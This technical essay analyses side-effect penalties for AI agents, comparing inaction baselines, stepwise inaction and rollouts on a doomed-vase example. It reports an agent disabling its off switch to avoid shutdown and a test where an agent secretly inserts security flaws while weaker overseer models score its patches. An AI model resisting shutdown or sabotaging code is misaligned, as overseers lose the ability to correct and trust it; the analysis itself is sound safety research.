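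Adding the inaction baseline changed the results only in Sushi. Nothing moves by itself in the other four worlds, so without the AI's actions they stay as they were at the start. In these tests, the baseline removed interference without adding side effects. The agents also got similar results without an exact model of inaction. They used what they had seen happen after a no-op and assumed that nothing would change where they had never tried one.

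None of the five worlds tested whether an agent would break something that was about to break anyway. The experiments support the penalty of 0 for standing by, but the penalties for joining in the harm and speeding it up have only been calculated.

### Harm that is only probable

The belt always breaks the vase, but Krakovna and colleagues imagine a human who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The AI should not interfere with the human in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

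When chance plays a part, there is no single world in which the AI did nothing, so the baseline state becomes a random variable, as Naiff and Goel note. One response is to average over its possible values. Suppose the human passes during the first step, only losses count and β = 1. A broken vase then adds a penalty of 0.9 at every step, because the baseline vase is whole with probability 0.9, and the total is 90. Another response is to compare the real world with the one in which the AI did nothing and the human does the same thing. In a simulator this means fixing the random seed, the number from which the program generates all its chance events.

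| What the human would do | What the AI does | Averaged baseline | Fixed seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase (10%) | Stands by | 90 | 0 |
| Break the vase (10%) | Stops the human | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase (10%) | Breaks it first | 90 | 0 |
| Leave it whole (90%) | Stands by | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it whole (90%) | Breaks it | 90 | 100 |

With the averaged baseline, an AI that always stands by has an expected penalty of 9, while one that keeps the human away from the vase has none, so the AI again has an incentive to interfere. The future-tasks reward, as written, has the same problem because it samples random outcomes separately for the two imaginary agents. After the human has passed, the probability that both worlds contain an intact vase is 0.81 if the AI stood by and 0.9 if it guarded the vase. This is why the guarantee covers only deterministic worlds.

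Fixing the seed removes the incentive, and the AI gets the full penalty of 100 for breaking a vase that would have survived. It gets no penalty if the human was about to break the vase, so an AI that could foresee the accident could smash the vase at that moment without being penalized, just as it can on the belt.

The researchers proposed refining their definition so that doing nothing must be the best policy for each seed. They did not know how to apply this outside a simulator, where there is no seed to hold constant. On AXRP, Krakovna called the idea "not very satisfying" and said the problem was open.

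Recent work offers a partial substitute for the seed. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) trained models that take an observed event and predict how it would have gone under a different action with the same luck. They aimed to help agents learn faster and did not study impact penalties. In one experiment, they trained an ordinary predictive model on recorded play of Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over randomly generated obstacles. They ran the model backwards to recover the randomness behind an observed frame, then forwards with another action. The obstacles stayed nearly the same, and the pixel error was 2.34, compared with 9.57 when the model generated the future afresh.

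The same data can fit several accounts of how chance affects the outcome. Suppose the vase's fate depends on a random number from 1 to 10, drawn as the human enters. On one account, the vase falls if the number is 1, whatever the AI does. On another, it falls on a 1 if the AI stands still and on a 10 if the AI moves. On both accounts, the vase falls 10% of the time for either action, so no record of separate visits could distinguish them. If the AI moves and the vase falls, the first account implies that it would have fallen anyway, while the second implies that it would have survived had the AI stood still. Kim and colleagues show that this ambiguity does not bias their training method, which needs only the averages to be right. But an impact penalty in this example would be 0 on the first account and 100 on the second.

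The problem grows with time, since this baseline requires a simulation that starts when the AI does and runs alongside reality. Lindner and colleagues warn that in a chaotic environment, almost any action makes the real world differ greatly from the simulated one. The AI would then receive a large penalty for everything it did.

### When others would ruin nearly everything

The initial inaction baseline protects only what would have survived without the AI. Schimpf and Fluri, participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, give an extreme example in their criticism of the future-tasks method. They imagine an AI whose task reward is unsafe, so that only the added reward restrains it. If this AI does nothing, someone will build a second AI that takes the Earth apart for its own purposes. Even if the first AI prevents this in reality, the Earth is still destroyed in the simulated baseline,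 where the first AI does nothing. They argue that from then on the added reward is 0 whatever the first AI does, so it pursues its unsafe task reward without restraint.

After the ruin, the reference agent cannot reach any goal that needs an intact Earth, so N(s′) is infinite for each of these goals and their value is 0. Relative reachability gives the same result. No state x that needs an intact Earth is reachable from the baseline s′, so max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0) is 0 for every such state. The AI could therefore save a city from the second AI and then demolish the city without penalty. Similarly, if the AI lifts the vase off the belt and smashes it at time 3 or later, a losses-only penalty is 0.

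Some of the reward remains, contrary to the claim that all of it falls to 0, because the paper draws future tasks evenly from all possible states, including states of a ruined world. The reference agent can still reach those states. An AI that has prevented the ruin can reach them only by causing it, which takes extra steps, so it earns less than it would in a ruined world. The remaining reward therefore slightly favours ruin, for the same reason that agents with a discounted measure put the vase back. A measure that counts all changes would make this much worse, because it would penalise the AI for everything it had saved for as long as those things stayed intact.

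The hypothesis leaves the penalty unchanged until the moment the others would have struck. If the ruin would come at time 100, the penalty for destroying something now is 63.03 instead of the usual 100, and if it would come at time 1,000, the penalty is almost the full 100. The penalty for later steps nearly disappears only if the ruin is close to certain. With an averaged baseline and an even chance of ruin, the AI would still receive half the usual penalty for each step after the ruin would have come. The penalty still fully protects anything the second AI would have spared.

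Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiment and presented the argument as a hypothesis. The published gridworlds do not test it either, but Sushi would if it were changed slightly to reward the agent for destroying a dish it had earlier taken off the belt.

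## When does stepwise inaction charge full price, and when nothing?

The stepwise inaction baseline fully penalizes the AI for breaking a doomed vase at any step before the one in which the vase would have broken anyway, and doesn't penalize it at that step. This is because the baseline replaces only the AI's last action with a no-op. The penalties below are for the baseline without rollouts.

### A single charge

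If the AI smashes the vase at time 0, the vase is broken at time 1. A no-op would have left it whole, so the deviation is 1. The next comparison starts from the actual state, where the vase is already broken and a no-op leaves it broken, so the deviation is 0. If the AI waits until time 1 to smash the vase, the deviation for that step is also 1. If it waits until time 2 and pushes the vase just as it falls, the vase is broken at time 3 either way, so the deviation is 0.

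The table gives each charge with β = 1, before discounting.

| Act | Only losses count | All changes count |
|---|---|---|
| Standing by | 0 | 0 |
| Joining in (a push at the last step) | 0 | 0 |
| Smashing the vase two steps early | 1 | 1 |
| Smashing the vase one step early | 1 | 1 |
| Shoving the vase along the belt, so that it falls one step early | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue with time to spare | 0 | 0 |
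| Rescue at the last step | 0 | 1 |
| New harm | 1 | 1 |

With the other two baselines, a new harm added 100 to the AI's penalty, because the AI was penalized again at every later step. Stepwise inaction penalizes it once, and a designer who wants the same deterrent can make β a hundred times larger. But changing β does not change the ratio between the penalties for different acts. Smashing the doomed vase added 1.99 with the other baselines, about 2% of the penalty for a new harm, whereas stepwise inaction penalizes both acts equally.

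The AI can avoid this charge by being less direct. Suppose it shoves the vase one place along the belt at time 0 and then does nothing. At time 1 the vase is still whole, and the AI could still lift it off, so the charge is 0. At time 2 the vase is broken, but by then a no-op would also have led to a broken vase, so the charge is 0 again. Smashing the vase at time 1 would have broken it at exactly the same moment and cost 1. (If reachability is discounted, the shove may cost slightly more than 0, since it can change how many steps the AI needs to reach some states.)

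Stepwise inaction protects a vase that the AI has saved. Once the vase is off the belt, it is also off the belt in every later baseline, so smashing it incurs a penalty of 1. With initial inaction and a losses-only measure, smashing it could go unpenalized. The AI also has no reason to put the vase back. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, each change is penalized only once, when the AI is rewarded for it, so undoing the change later doesn't reduce the penalty.

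### Why a doomed vase counts as intact

Turner and colleagues' attainable-utility penalty, the sum over goals of |Q_g(s, a) − Q_g(s, ∅)|, shows why the vase still counts in full while it is on the belt. The no-op in this formula lasts only one step. After that step, each Q_g is calculated as if the AI does whatever best serves goal g, even if the real AI does not intend to.

For example, a single goal might give a reward of 1 for each time step at which the vase is whole, including the present one. With γ = 0.99, a vase that stays whole forever is worth 100, and one that the AI smashes now is worth 1.

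| The vase | Value after a no-op | Value after smashing | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on a belt | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| On the belt, and the AI can still lift it off | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Three steps from breaking, and the AI cannot save it | 2.97 | 1 | 1.97 |
| A hundred steps from breaking, and the AI cannot save it | 63.40 | 1 | 62.40 |
| One step from breaking | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, an AI that cared only about the vase would do nothing now and lift it off at the next step. The doomed vase is therefore worth as much as a safe one, and smashing it brings the same penalty. In the third row, the AI can hit the vase but cannot lift it. Unless the AI breaks it, the vase will be whole at times 0, 1 and 2, which are worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97. Smashing it now loses the last two, so the penalty covers only the time the vase had left.

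That penalty of 1.97 is almost the same as the total of 1.99 under the initial inaction baseline, and the small difference comes from one step of discounting. Relative reachability gives a still lower penalty when the vase can no longer be saved. Nearly all the states with an intact vase are already unreachable, so smashing it rules out only the few in which the vase is on the last stretch of the belt.

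The penalty therefore depends on what the AI is able to do, not on who started the harm. A robot with a gripper would receive a penalty of 99 for smashing the vase, while a robot beside the same belt with only a hammer would receive 1.97, even though the owner loses the same vase at the same moment.

Turner and colleagues' scaling, which divides the penalty by the total value of all the goals after a no-op, can bring the scores for smashing a doomed vase and a safe one closer together. If the vase is the only goal, smashing a doomed one scores 1.97 / 2.97, or 0.66, not far below the 0.99 for a safe one. Adding a second goal worth 100 and unrelated to the vase changes the scores to 0.02 and 0.50. The scaling therefore preserves the reduction for a doomed vase when the set of goals is large and varied, but removes most of it when the set is narrow.

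The assumption that the AI might still save the vase also has an odd effect when the AI's task lies beyond a door that locks behind it. If the AI leaves at time 0, it can no longer save the vase, whose value falls from 100 to 2.97, so the penalty is 97.03. It can avoid any penalty by standing idle until the vase is one step from breaking and then leaving. It can also avoid any penalty by lifting the vase off the belt before it leaves, which gets it through the door one step sooner, or many steps sooner if the belt is longer. An AI that needs to finish quickly therefore has a reason to interfere with the belt, even when the belt carries someone's lunch instead of a vase.

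Krakovna and colleagues' definition of an interference incentive does not cover this case, because it sets the task reward to zero, which leaves the AI no reason to go anywhere. Turner and colleagues' pallet test is also unlikely to reveal it, because reaching the goal square ended the episode and made all the auxiliary goals worthless, whether or not the agent had blocked the pallet.

The formula solves a problem that the initial inaction baseline left open, because the designer no longer needs to know what would have happened under the same random events if the AI had done nothing. Suppose a human has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase in the next step, and the AI cannot prevent it. Q already averages over the possible outcomes, so its value after a no-op is 1 + 0.9 × 99 = 90.1. The penalty for smashing the vase is 89.1. The penalty for doing nothing is exactly 0 whether or not the human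 knocks the vase over, because the formula subtracts the no-op's value from itself.

### Disabling an off switch early

Stepwise inaction doesn't penalize a rescue with time to spare, for the same reason that it heavily penalizes smashing: after a no-op, the AI could still carry out the rescue one step later. This does no harm with a vase, but Turner and colleagues describe a case in which it does. An AI will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within the first two time steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the AI is not shut down.

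A penalty that compared disabling the switch with actually being shut down would be about 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the paper's discount factor of 0.996. But if the AI does nothing at step 1, it can still disable the switch at step 2. Waiting therefore loses it almost nothing, so disabling the switch at once gets almost no penalty. Turner and colleagues give the penalty as 1, but the reward they print makes it 0, since the AI is on at every step in both cases. A penalty of 1 fits a goal that starts giving reward only when the switch is disabled. Either value is tiny compared with 250.

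If the AI waits until step 2, a no-op leads to shutdown and the penalty for disabling the switch rises to 249. This discourages the AI from resisting shutdown at the last moment but not earlier, so an AI that can plan ahead would act early.

Their experiments support this. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 gridworlds, every agent with the stepwise baseline also used rollouts, but Turner and colleagues included a learning agent that used only the one-step formula. It achieved the best outcome in four of their five gridworlds but disabled the off switch in the fifth.

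The agent left the switch alone only when the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1, which is poor evidence that a heavier penalty solves the problem. Finishing the task makes every auxiliary goal worthless, so it has a scaled penalty of 1 and a net reward of 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, the agent loses reward by finishing, so it has little reason to stay switched on.

### Coffee on a winding road

In the examples so far, the belt or other people caused the damage, but in some jobs doing nothing causes it. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this in the conclusion of their 2018 paper, with the example of an AI driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, a no-op would lead to a crash that spills any coffee in the car, so the AI gets no penalty if it spills the coffee while driving. The same applies to any other harm the crash would cause, including injuries to the passengers.

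Whether the AI avoids a penalty for spilling the coffee depends on the length of a time step. At 90 kilometres an hour, a car travels 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second. If the AI lets go of the wheel for that long, it can usually correct the steering at the next step, so the coffee counts as safe and the AI gets the full penalty for spilling it. In five seconds the car travels 125 metres, and on a winding road the AI may then be unable to prevent a crash. With a one-step comparison, the AI therefore avoids the penalty only when a single no-op makes the crash unavoidable. It avoids the penalty in more cases with rollouts, because they leave the simulated AI idle until the car has crashed.

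If a single no-op makes the crash unavoidable and all changes count, stepwise inaction also penalizes the AI for steering, because staying on the road is then a large departure from the baseline. It penalizes a last-minute rescue for the same reason.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but this default is specific to driving, and they wanted a penalty that works without knowledge of the task. Lindner and colleagues consider unsafe no-ops a particularly serious problem for stepwise inaction, which restarts the no-op from the AI's current state. The initial inaction baseline can fail in the same way if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. Experts could write a policy known to be safe for each job, but this takes time and is not always feasible. Lindner and colleagues call designing safe baselines for continuous control an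 open problem, and say that impact penalties cannot be used there until someone solves it.

This reflects a disagreement about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, whereas Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent only what happens by default, good or bad. The coffee example is a problem for both views because the baseline is unsafe and also filters out a spill that the AI caused. The AI keeps the car on the road, so no crash occurs, and the coffee is on the floor only because the AI spilled it.

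### What people expected the AI to do

Rohin Shah, first author of the toy-train study, has raised a related objection. If the impact of other drivers is measured against their doing nothing, the comparison is with a road on which they have all lost consciousness at the wheel. There would be crashes everywhere, and you would be stuck in an enormous traffic jam. By this measure, other drivers have a huge effect on you all the time just by driving normally.

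Shah suggested comparing an agent's behaviour with what people expected it to do. Normal driving then has almost no impact, while passing out at the wheel and causing a crash has a large one. He offered this as an account of what people mean by impact, and had no firm view on whether it would make a good penalty. But he thought the driving case counted against stepwise inaction both as an account of impact and as a penalty.

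Krakovna had defended the comparison with inaction as a way to separate one agent's effects from another's. If one passenger on a crowded bus steps on your foot and another steals your wallet, you find the first passenger's impact by imagining that this passenger did nothing while the thief still took the wallet. Krakovna agreed with Shah that the stepwise form had problems and was probably not the final answer. If the comparison started earlier, the other driver would never leave the garage, which avoids the imaginary crashes but brings back offsetting. Shah replied that the roads would then always be empty, so every other car would count as an impact because it stops you from speeding. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, whereas a simulated episode has an obvious start.

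Krakovna's main reservation was that an expectation is also a counterfactual, and requires a lot of information from people. Expectations are subjective and hard to elicit, and someone may be surprised by an event and still feel they should have seen it coming. Shah accepted that he had no clear way to turn the idea into code.

Applied to the earlier examples, Shah's baseline would penalize the AI for spilling the coffee, since passengers expect a driver to stay on the road without spilling anything. It could also penalize the AI for doing nothing. If the belt's owner had installed the AI to catch falling vases, letting one fall would depart from what the owner expected. The inaction baselines cannot penalize the AI for this, because by construction they assign no penalty to doing nothing.

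### One-step comparisons in recent work

Researchers still use comparisons with inaction. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), work on side effects typically penalizes deviations from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses the one-step difference Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) and penalizes only negative effects, so even a last-minute rescue would incur no penalty.

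Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the attainable-utility formula to agents built on language models. They replace the values Q with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker models, and replace the no-op with a designated baseline action a₀:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for the action. The overseers need not assume, when they score it, that the agent will act well from the next step on, so whether a doomed vase counts as intact would depend on their judgement, not on the formula.

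The system also adjusts the penalty's weight as it runs. If α is the acceptable rate of harm and ℓ is the harm just observed, between 0 and 1, the weight changes by η(ℓ − α) after each action, where η sets the size of the adjustment. The weight therefore rises when ℓ is above α and falls when ℓ is below it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm is at most α plus a term that shrinks over time. Their proof assumes that the baseline action never does any harm, which is false on the winding road.

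The first test of the method used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. An agent wrote three patches for each problem, with different amounts of effort. In half the cases, on average, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten weaker models scored every patch, and the baseline action was to submit the one with the least effort. With no penalty, the system submitted a flawed patch 55% of the time and solved 29% of the problems. With a target of 5%, it submitted a flawed patch 5% of the time and solved 14.3%, compared with 12% for always choosing the baseline. No harm was in progress before the agent acted, so the least-effort patch was a safe default.

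The second test used text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which players can lie, steal or kill to get ahead. These games have no action for doing nothing, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. Only violations above that minimum counted as harm. In one game, a target of 10% reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9%. Under this rule, the agent is not penalized for harm that no available action would have avoided, whereas stepwise inaction exempts harm that would have occurred if the agent had done nothing.

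The third test did contain a natural process. Animals of eight species appeared and died at random in a grid of 120 cells, with more appearing in summer than in winter, while an agent crossed the grid to reach a goal. The baseline action was to stay put. The harm from a move was the number of animals in the cell the agent entered, and any number above zero counted as a violation. Treading on an animal that was about to die therefore counted the same as treading on one that would have lived, much as smashing a doomed vase early gets the same penalty as smashing a safe one. Staying put could also count as harm if there were animals in the agent's cell, although the proof assumes that the baseline action is harmless.

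The agent with the adjustable weight earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for one with a fixed weight, at similar violation rates of about 23%. This supports adjusting the weight when conditions change, but the test did not measure whether the animals would have died anyway. None of the three tests isolated a harm that another agent had already begun and that the AI could join or speed up.

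## What do inaction rollouts do to the charge for speeding up a harm?

With inaction rollouts, the penalty for speeding up a harm is a small fraction of the penalty for causing a new one. Under the one-step comparison, an AI that smashed a doomed vase two steps early received the same penalty as one that smashed a safe vase. With rollouts and a discount factor of 0.99, it receives about 2% of that penalty. Rollouts also penalize the AI for shoving the vase along the belt, which the one-step comparison did not.

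### Comparing two simulated futures

Inaction rollouts are meant to catch delayed effects, which the one-step comparison misses. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the AI places a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. The one-step comparison doesn't charge the AI for the break.

A comment on the forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes rollouts as comparing the action followed by k no-ops with k + 1 no-ops, for every positive k. Two steps into the first simulation, the vase on the belt is broken, whereas in the second the AI never put it there.

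To turn the two futures into a number, Krakovna and colleagues give each starting state a rollout value:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(s⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state reached from s after k no-ops, and the sum runs over all k ≥ 0. V is whatever the deviation measure tracks, such as the reachability of one state or the best total for one goal. The penalty compares the rollout values of the two starting states and, as before, counts either losses only or all changes.

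The weights (1 − γ)γᵏ add up to 1. If the discount factor γ is the chance that the task continues for another step, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020, each weight is the chance that the task ends after exactly k more steps. The rollout value is then what the designer can expect to find at the end of the task if the AI does nothing until then. A new harm will be there whenever the task ends, but a harm that the AI only brought forward makes a difference only if the task ends before the vase would have broken anyway.

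### Moving a harm closer

In the running example, V is 1 while the vase is whole and the AI could still save it, and 0 once it is broken. If the vase is a steps from breaking, only the first a terms of the sum count:

RV = (1 − γ) · (1 + γ + … + γᵃ⁻¹) = 1 − γᵃ

Suppose a no-op would have left the vase b steps from breaking, and the AI's action leaves it only a steps away. The charge is the difference between the two rollout values:

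(1 − γᵇ) − (1 − γᵃ) = γᵃ − γᵇ

This result and the figures below are derived from the published sum, not measured. The value of a is 0 for a smashed vase, and γᵇ is 0 for a vase that would never have broken.

| Act | Steps to breaking after the act (a) | Steps to breaking after a no-op (b) | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining in at the last step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoving the vase along the belt, so that it falls one step early | 1 | 2 | 0.0099 |
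| Smashing the vase two steps early | 0 | 2 | 0.0199 |
| Smashing a vase three steps early, on a longer belt | 0 | 3 | 0.0297 |
| Placing a safe vase two steps from breaking | 2 | never | 0.9801 |
| New harm | 0 | never | 1 |

The shove, which brought no charge under the one-step comparison, now brings the same discounted charge as smashing the vase one step later. Smashing the vase at time 1 brings a charge of 0.01, which is 0.0099 when discounted to time 0. More generally, if the AI brings the break forward in several small moves, each charge starts from the break time where the last one ended, so the terms in between cancel. The discounted total depends only on when the vase breaks and when it would have broken without the AI.

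If all changes count, rollouts also penalize rescue. Under the one-step comparison, lifting the vase off the belt at time 0 carried no penalty. With rollouts, the no-op future contains a broken vase from its third moment on, so the rescue gets a penalty of γ² = 0.9801. That is about 49 times the penalty for smashing the vase, the same ratio as under the initial inaction baseline.

Turner and colleagues wanted this effect for the off switch. If an AI disables the switch early, it stays on in one simulated future and shuts down in the other, so it receives a large penalty. Their planning agent, which combined the stepwise baseline with rollouts and counted all changes, achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds, including the one where the one-step learner had disabled the switch. But the formula treats an off switch that the AI should leave alone the same way as a vase that it might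 do well to save.

The robot that has only a hammer gets an even smaller penalty for smashing a vase on the belt. Because it can't save the vase, V already falls as the vase nears the end of the belt, and the rollout discounts those falling values again. For the goal of keeping the vase whole, the penalty for smashing it two steps early is about 0.0003, on a scale where the penalty for a new harm is 1.

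#### A discrepancy in the published formula

Anyone who repeats these calculations should start from the sum. For deterministic worlds, the 2019 text by Krakovna and colleagues also prints a recursive form:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · (V(s) + γ · RV(I(s)))

I(s) is the state after one no-op. This form multiplies every later term by a further 1 − γ, so it does not agree with the sum. The recursion that does agree is

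RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

The slip matters for harms in progress. Taken literally, with γ = 0.99, the printed recursion gives each moment about 1% of the weight of the one before, which makes it almost the same as the one-step comparison. Placing a safe vase two steps from breaking would then incur about 0.01% of the penalty for a new harm, and smashing a doomed vase two steps early would incur 99.99%.

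The gridworld results do not distinguish the two versions. In the Vase world, every penalty with the stepwise baseline performed well, and the agent left the rescued vase off the belt. Both versions put some charge on returning the vase, and even a tiny charge would have been enough to deter the agent, since it got no reward for returning it. The off-switch world might have been more informative, but the researchers had no stepwise results there because their recursive implementation assumed a deterministic world.

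### Which vases would the AI smash?

Suppose the designer sets β so that a new harm costs 10, and a shortcut through a vase earns the AI an extra reward of 1. A safe vase is then well protected. A vase with n steps left is protected only if

10 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ) > 1

The charge is 0.96 at ten steps and 1.05 at eleven, so the AI smashes anything due to break within ten steps but nothing that would last longer.

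The cut-off rises with the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used, the AI would smash anything due to break within 26 steps, and with γ = 0.999, anything due to break within 105. As γ approaches 1, and the AI gives more weight to the distant future, the charge for bringing a harm forward by any fixed number of steps approaches zero, while the charge for a new harm stays at 10.

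Weighting the simulated moments differently can't avoid a trade-off between two charges, as long as the weights add up to 1. The charge for smashing a vase that has n steps left is the combined weight of the first n moments, when it would still have been whole. The charge for placing a safe vase n steps from breaking is the combined weight of all the later moments. The two charges always add up to 1, as 0.0199 and 0.9801 do in the table, because placing a safe vase n steps from breaking and then smashing it amounts to destroying a safe vase.

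The one-step comparison is one extreme of this trade-off because it puts all the weight on the first moment. It charges in full for smashing a doomed vase and nothing for placing a safe vase on the belt. Lowering the discount factor for the rollouts alone, from 0.99 to 0.9, gives an intermediate result. Smashing the vase two steps early would then draw 19% of the charge for a new harm, but placing a safe vase ten steps from breaking would draw only 35%. Catching delayed harm conflicts with protecting doomed things here, and no choice of weights gives the full charge for both.

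### The same share under three comparisons

Smashing a doomed vase two steps early added 1.99 to the AI's total penalty with the initial-state and initial inaction baselines, 1 with the one-step comparison and 0.0199 with rollouts. The designer can rescale any of these figures through β, so the higher ones don't show that the initial baselines protect the vase best. It is more useful to compare each figure with the penalty for a new harm under the same baseline.

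Let n be the number of steps by which the AI brings the harm forward. Under the initial-state baseline, the AI's total penalty is 1/(1 − γ) if it smashes the vase now and γⁿ/(1 − γ) if it stands by. The AI can avoid only the difference, (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). Causing a new harm adds 1/(1 − γ) to the penalty for standing by, so speeding up a harm adds 1 − γⁿ times as much.

With the initial inaction baseline, standing by incurs no penalty, and smashing the vase incurs a penalty of 1 for each of the n steps on which the baseline vase is still whole. The discounted total is 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹, or (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). The total for a new harm is 1/(1 − γ), so the penalty for smashing the vase is again a fraction 1 − γⁿ of the penalty for a new harm.

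| Comparison | Two steps early, above standing by | New harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 1.99 | 100 | 1.99% |
| Initial inaction | 1.99 | 100 | 1.99% |
| Stepwise inaction, one step | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Stepwise inaction with summed rollouts | 0.0199 | 1 | 1.99% |

Only the one-step comparison charges the full amount for speeding up a harm. If the designer set β so that every method charged the same for a new harm, the one-step charge for smashing this vase would be about 50 times the others. The gap shrinks the longer the vase would otherwise have lasted. The other three methods charge 9.6% of the full amount for a harm brought forward by ten steps, about half for 69 steps and 99% for 500.

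Rollouts give the same penalty as the initial inaction baseline because both cover the same stretch of time. The initial inaction baseline adds a penalty at each step for as long as the real world differs from the undisturbed one. Rollouts simulate those steps in advance and apply the whole penalty at once. In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a commenter observes that rollouts effectively turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts at the moment of the act. The commenter was discussing an AI that builds a helper and then does nothing itself, but the point applies equally well to a single blow to a vase. The two methods give different penalties when the AI's earlier acts have changed what would happen next, for instance when it has already saved the vase or put it in danger.

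The equal shares also depend on the task continuing indefinitely. If the episode ends after 20 steps, the charge for a new harm at the start is only 18.21 with either of the initial baselines, while smashing the vase two steps early still adds 1.99, so the share rises to 10.9%. The rollout sum, as written, doesn't stop when the episode ends, so its share stays at 1.99%. A short test could therefore make the initial baselines look stricter about speeding up a harm than they would be in a long deployment.

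### Looking at one later moment

Turner and colleagues' planning agents compared the two simulated branches only at the end, time step nine, rather than summing over the whole future. Krakovna and colleagues note that this is simple to compute but misses any effect that appears after the chosen step.

For a harm in progress, the single check makes the penalty all or nothing. If the vase would have broken by the check anyway, both branches end with a broken vase and smashing it now incurs no penalty. If it would have lasted beyond the check, smashing it incurs the same penalty as a new harm. The next table compares the methods, with the check always nine steps after the states being compared. These figures are also derived.

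| Act | One step | Single check | Summed rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smashing a vase due to break in nine steps | 1 | 0 | 0.086 |
| Smashing a vase due to break in ten steps | 1 | 1 | 0.096 |
| Placing a safe vase two steps from breaking | 0 | 1 | 0.980 |
| Placing a safe vase twenty steps from breaking | 0 | 0 | 0.818 |
| Shoving a vase from fifteen steps away to ten | 0 | 0 | 0.044 |

In the last row, the AI can avoid the charge by acting in two steps. The charge for smashing a vase with fifteen steps left would be 1. But the AI can first shove the vase to ten steps from the end, which adds no charge because the vase is still whole at the check in both branches. One step later, a no-op would leave the vase nine steps from breaking, so smashing it adds no charge either. With summed rollouts, the total charge for the two moves is the same as for waiting one step and then smashing the vase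 outright.

Turner and colleagues report that their results were not sensitive to rollout length, as long as the rollout allowed for relevant interaction with the environment. That is reassuring for the side effects they tested, such as the off switch, which had to take effect within two steps, well within the rollout. It gives little evidence about speeding up a harm, since none of their five gridworlds rewarded an agent for hastening something that was going to break anyway.

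Checking at a random step would make the expected penalty change gradually with the timing of the break, rather than abruptly. Krakovna, posting as Vika, suggested something similar for the initial inaction baseline, where the comparison would be made after a random number of steps. If the check for a rollout fell k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ, the chance that it came after the hastened break but before the original one would be γᵃ − γᵇ. The expected penalty would be the same as in the summed version.

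*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) also offers an argument for this pattern of weights. It models a designer who will reveal the true goal to the AI at some unknown later time. If the designer knows only the average wait, the geometric distribution assumes the least beyond that average. Under it, the chance of the goal being revealed is the same at every step. An average wait of 100 steps means a 1% chance per step, which corresponds to γ = 0.99. Because the chance doesn't depend on how long the AI has already waited, the AI can act optimally without keeping track of the time.

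In their experiments, however, the correction always came at step 10. The score combined the true reward collected up to then with the best the agent could still achieve afterwards. At step 10 the designer finds the same broken vase whether it fell at step 8 or the AI smashed it at step 1. The second part of the score is therefore the same in both cases, and only a reward for having the vase in the meantime could make the totals differ.

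#### Harms that pass

The examples so far involve a vase that stays broken. For a temporary harm, it matters whether the penalty compares the futures' totals or compares the futures moment by moment. *(In)action rollouts*, another forum post, describes the moment-by-moment comparison as stricter.

Suppose a five-step power cut is due in ten steps, and the AI causes it now instead, so the later one never happens. Let V be 1 when the power is on and 0 when it is off. The charge for an additional five-step cut starting now would be 1 − γ⁵ = 0.049. If the penalty sums each future before comparing them, the power that people gain later offsets most of what they lose now, and the charge is 0.0047, or 9.6% of 0.049. If it compares each moment separately and counts only losses, the later gain offsets nothing and the charge is the full 0.049. The two versions agree for the vase, because smashing it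 early never leaves it in better condition later.

### What does the AI do after its action?

Both simulated futures assume that the AI does nothing after the first step. Lindner and colleagues accept this for the baseline branch but object to it for the branch that begins with the AI's action. For example, if the AI jumps, the rollout assumes it does nothing to land properly, so it would be penalized for a fall it could have avoided. They propose that future work develop other rollout policies, such as the AI's current policy.

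The assumption also makes anything that depends on the AI's continued work count as doomed, so destroying it is treated as speeding up a harm. Suppose an AI waters some plants that would die ten steps after it stopped. Because they die in the no-op future, the charge for tearing them up now is only 1 − γ¹⁰, or 9.6%, of the charge for a new harm, even though nothing was killing them as long as the AI kept watering them. Similarly, if an AI is driving a car that would crash two steps after it let go of the wheel, the charge for spilling coffee in the car is about 2% of what it would be in a parked car.

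When all changes count, the penalty for steering recurs at every turn of the wheel. The discussion below *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes this as a general problem with rollouts. In a simple case, a no-op leaves the car two steps from crashing, and steering leaves it three steps away. Each turn adds a penalty of γ² − γ³ = 0.0098. Over an endless drive, the discounted total is 0.98, the same as the penalty for saving the vase.

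Lindner and colleagues propose changing only the branch that follows the AI's action, which would let the jumper land. This would not protect the plants, because they would still die in the baseline branch. It would also penalize the AI repeatedly for the same plan. If the AI intended to smash an otherwise safe vase so that it was broken at time 5, the rollout from each earlier step would already contain the broken vase. The AI would be penalized at all five steps, even if it did nothing during the first four, and the discounted total would be 4.80 instead of 0.96.

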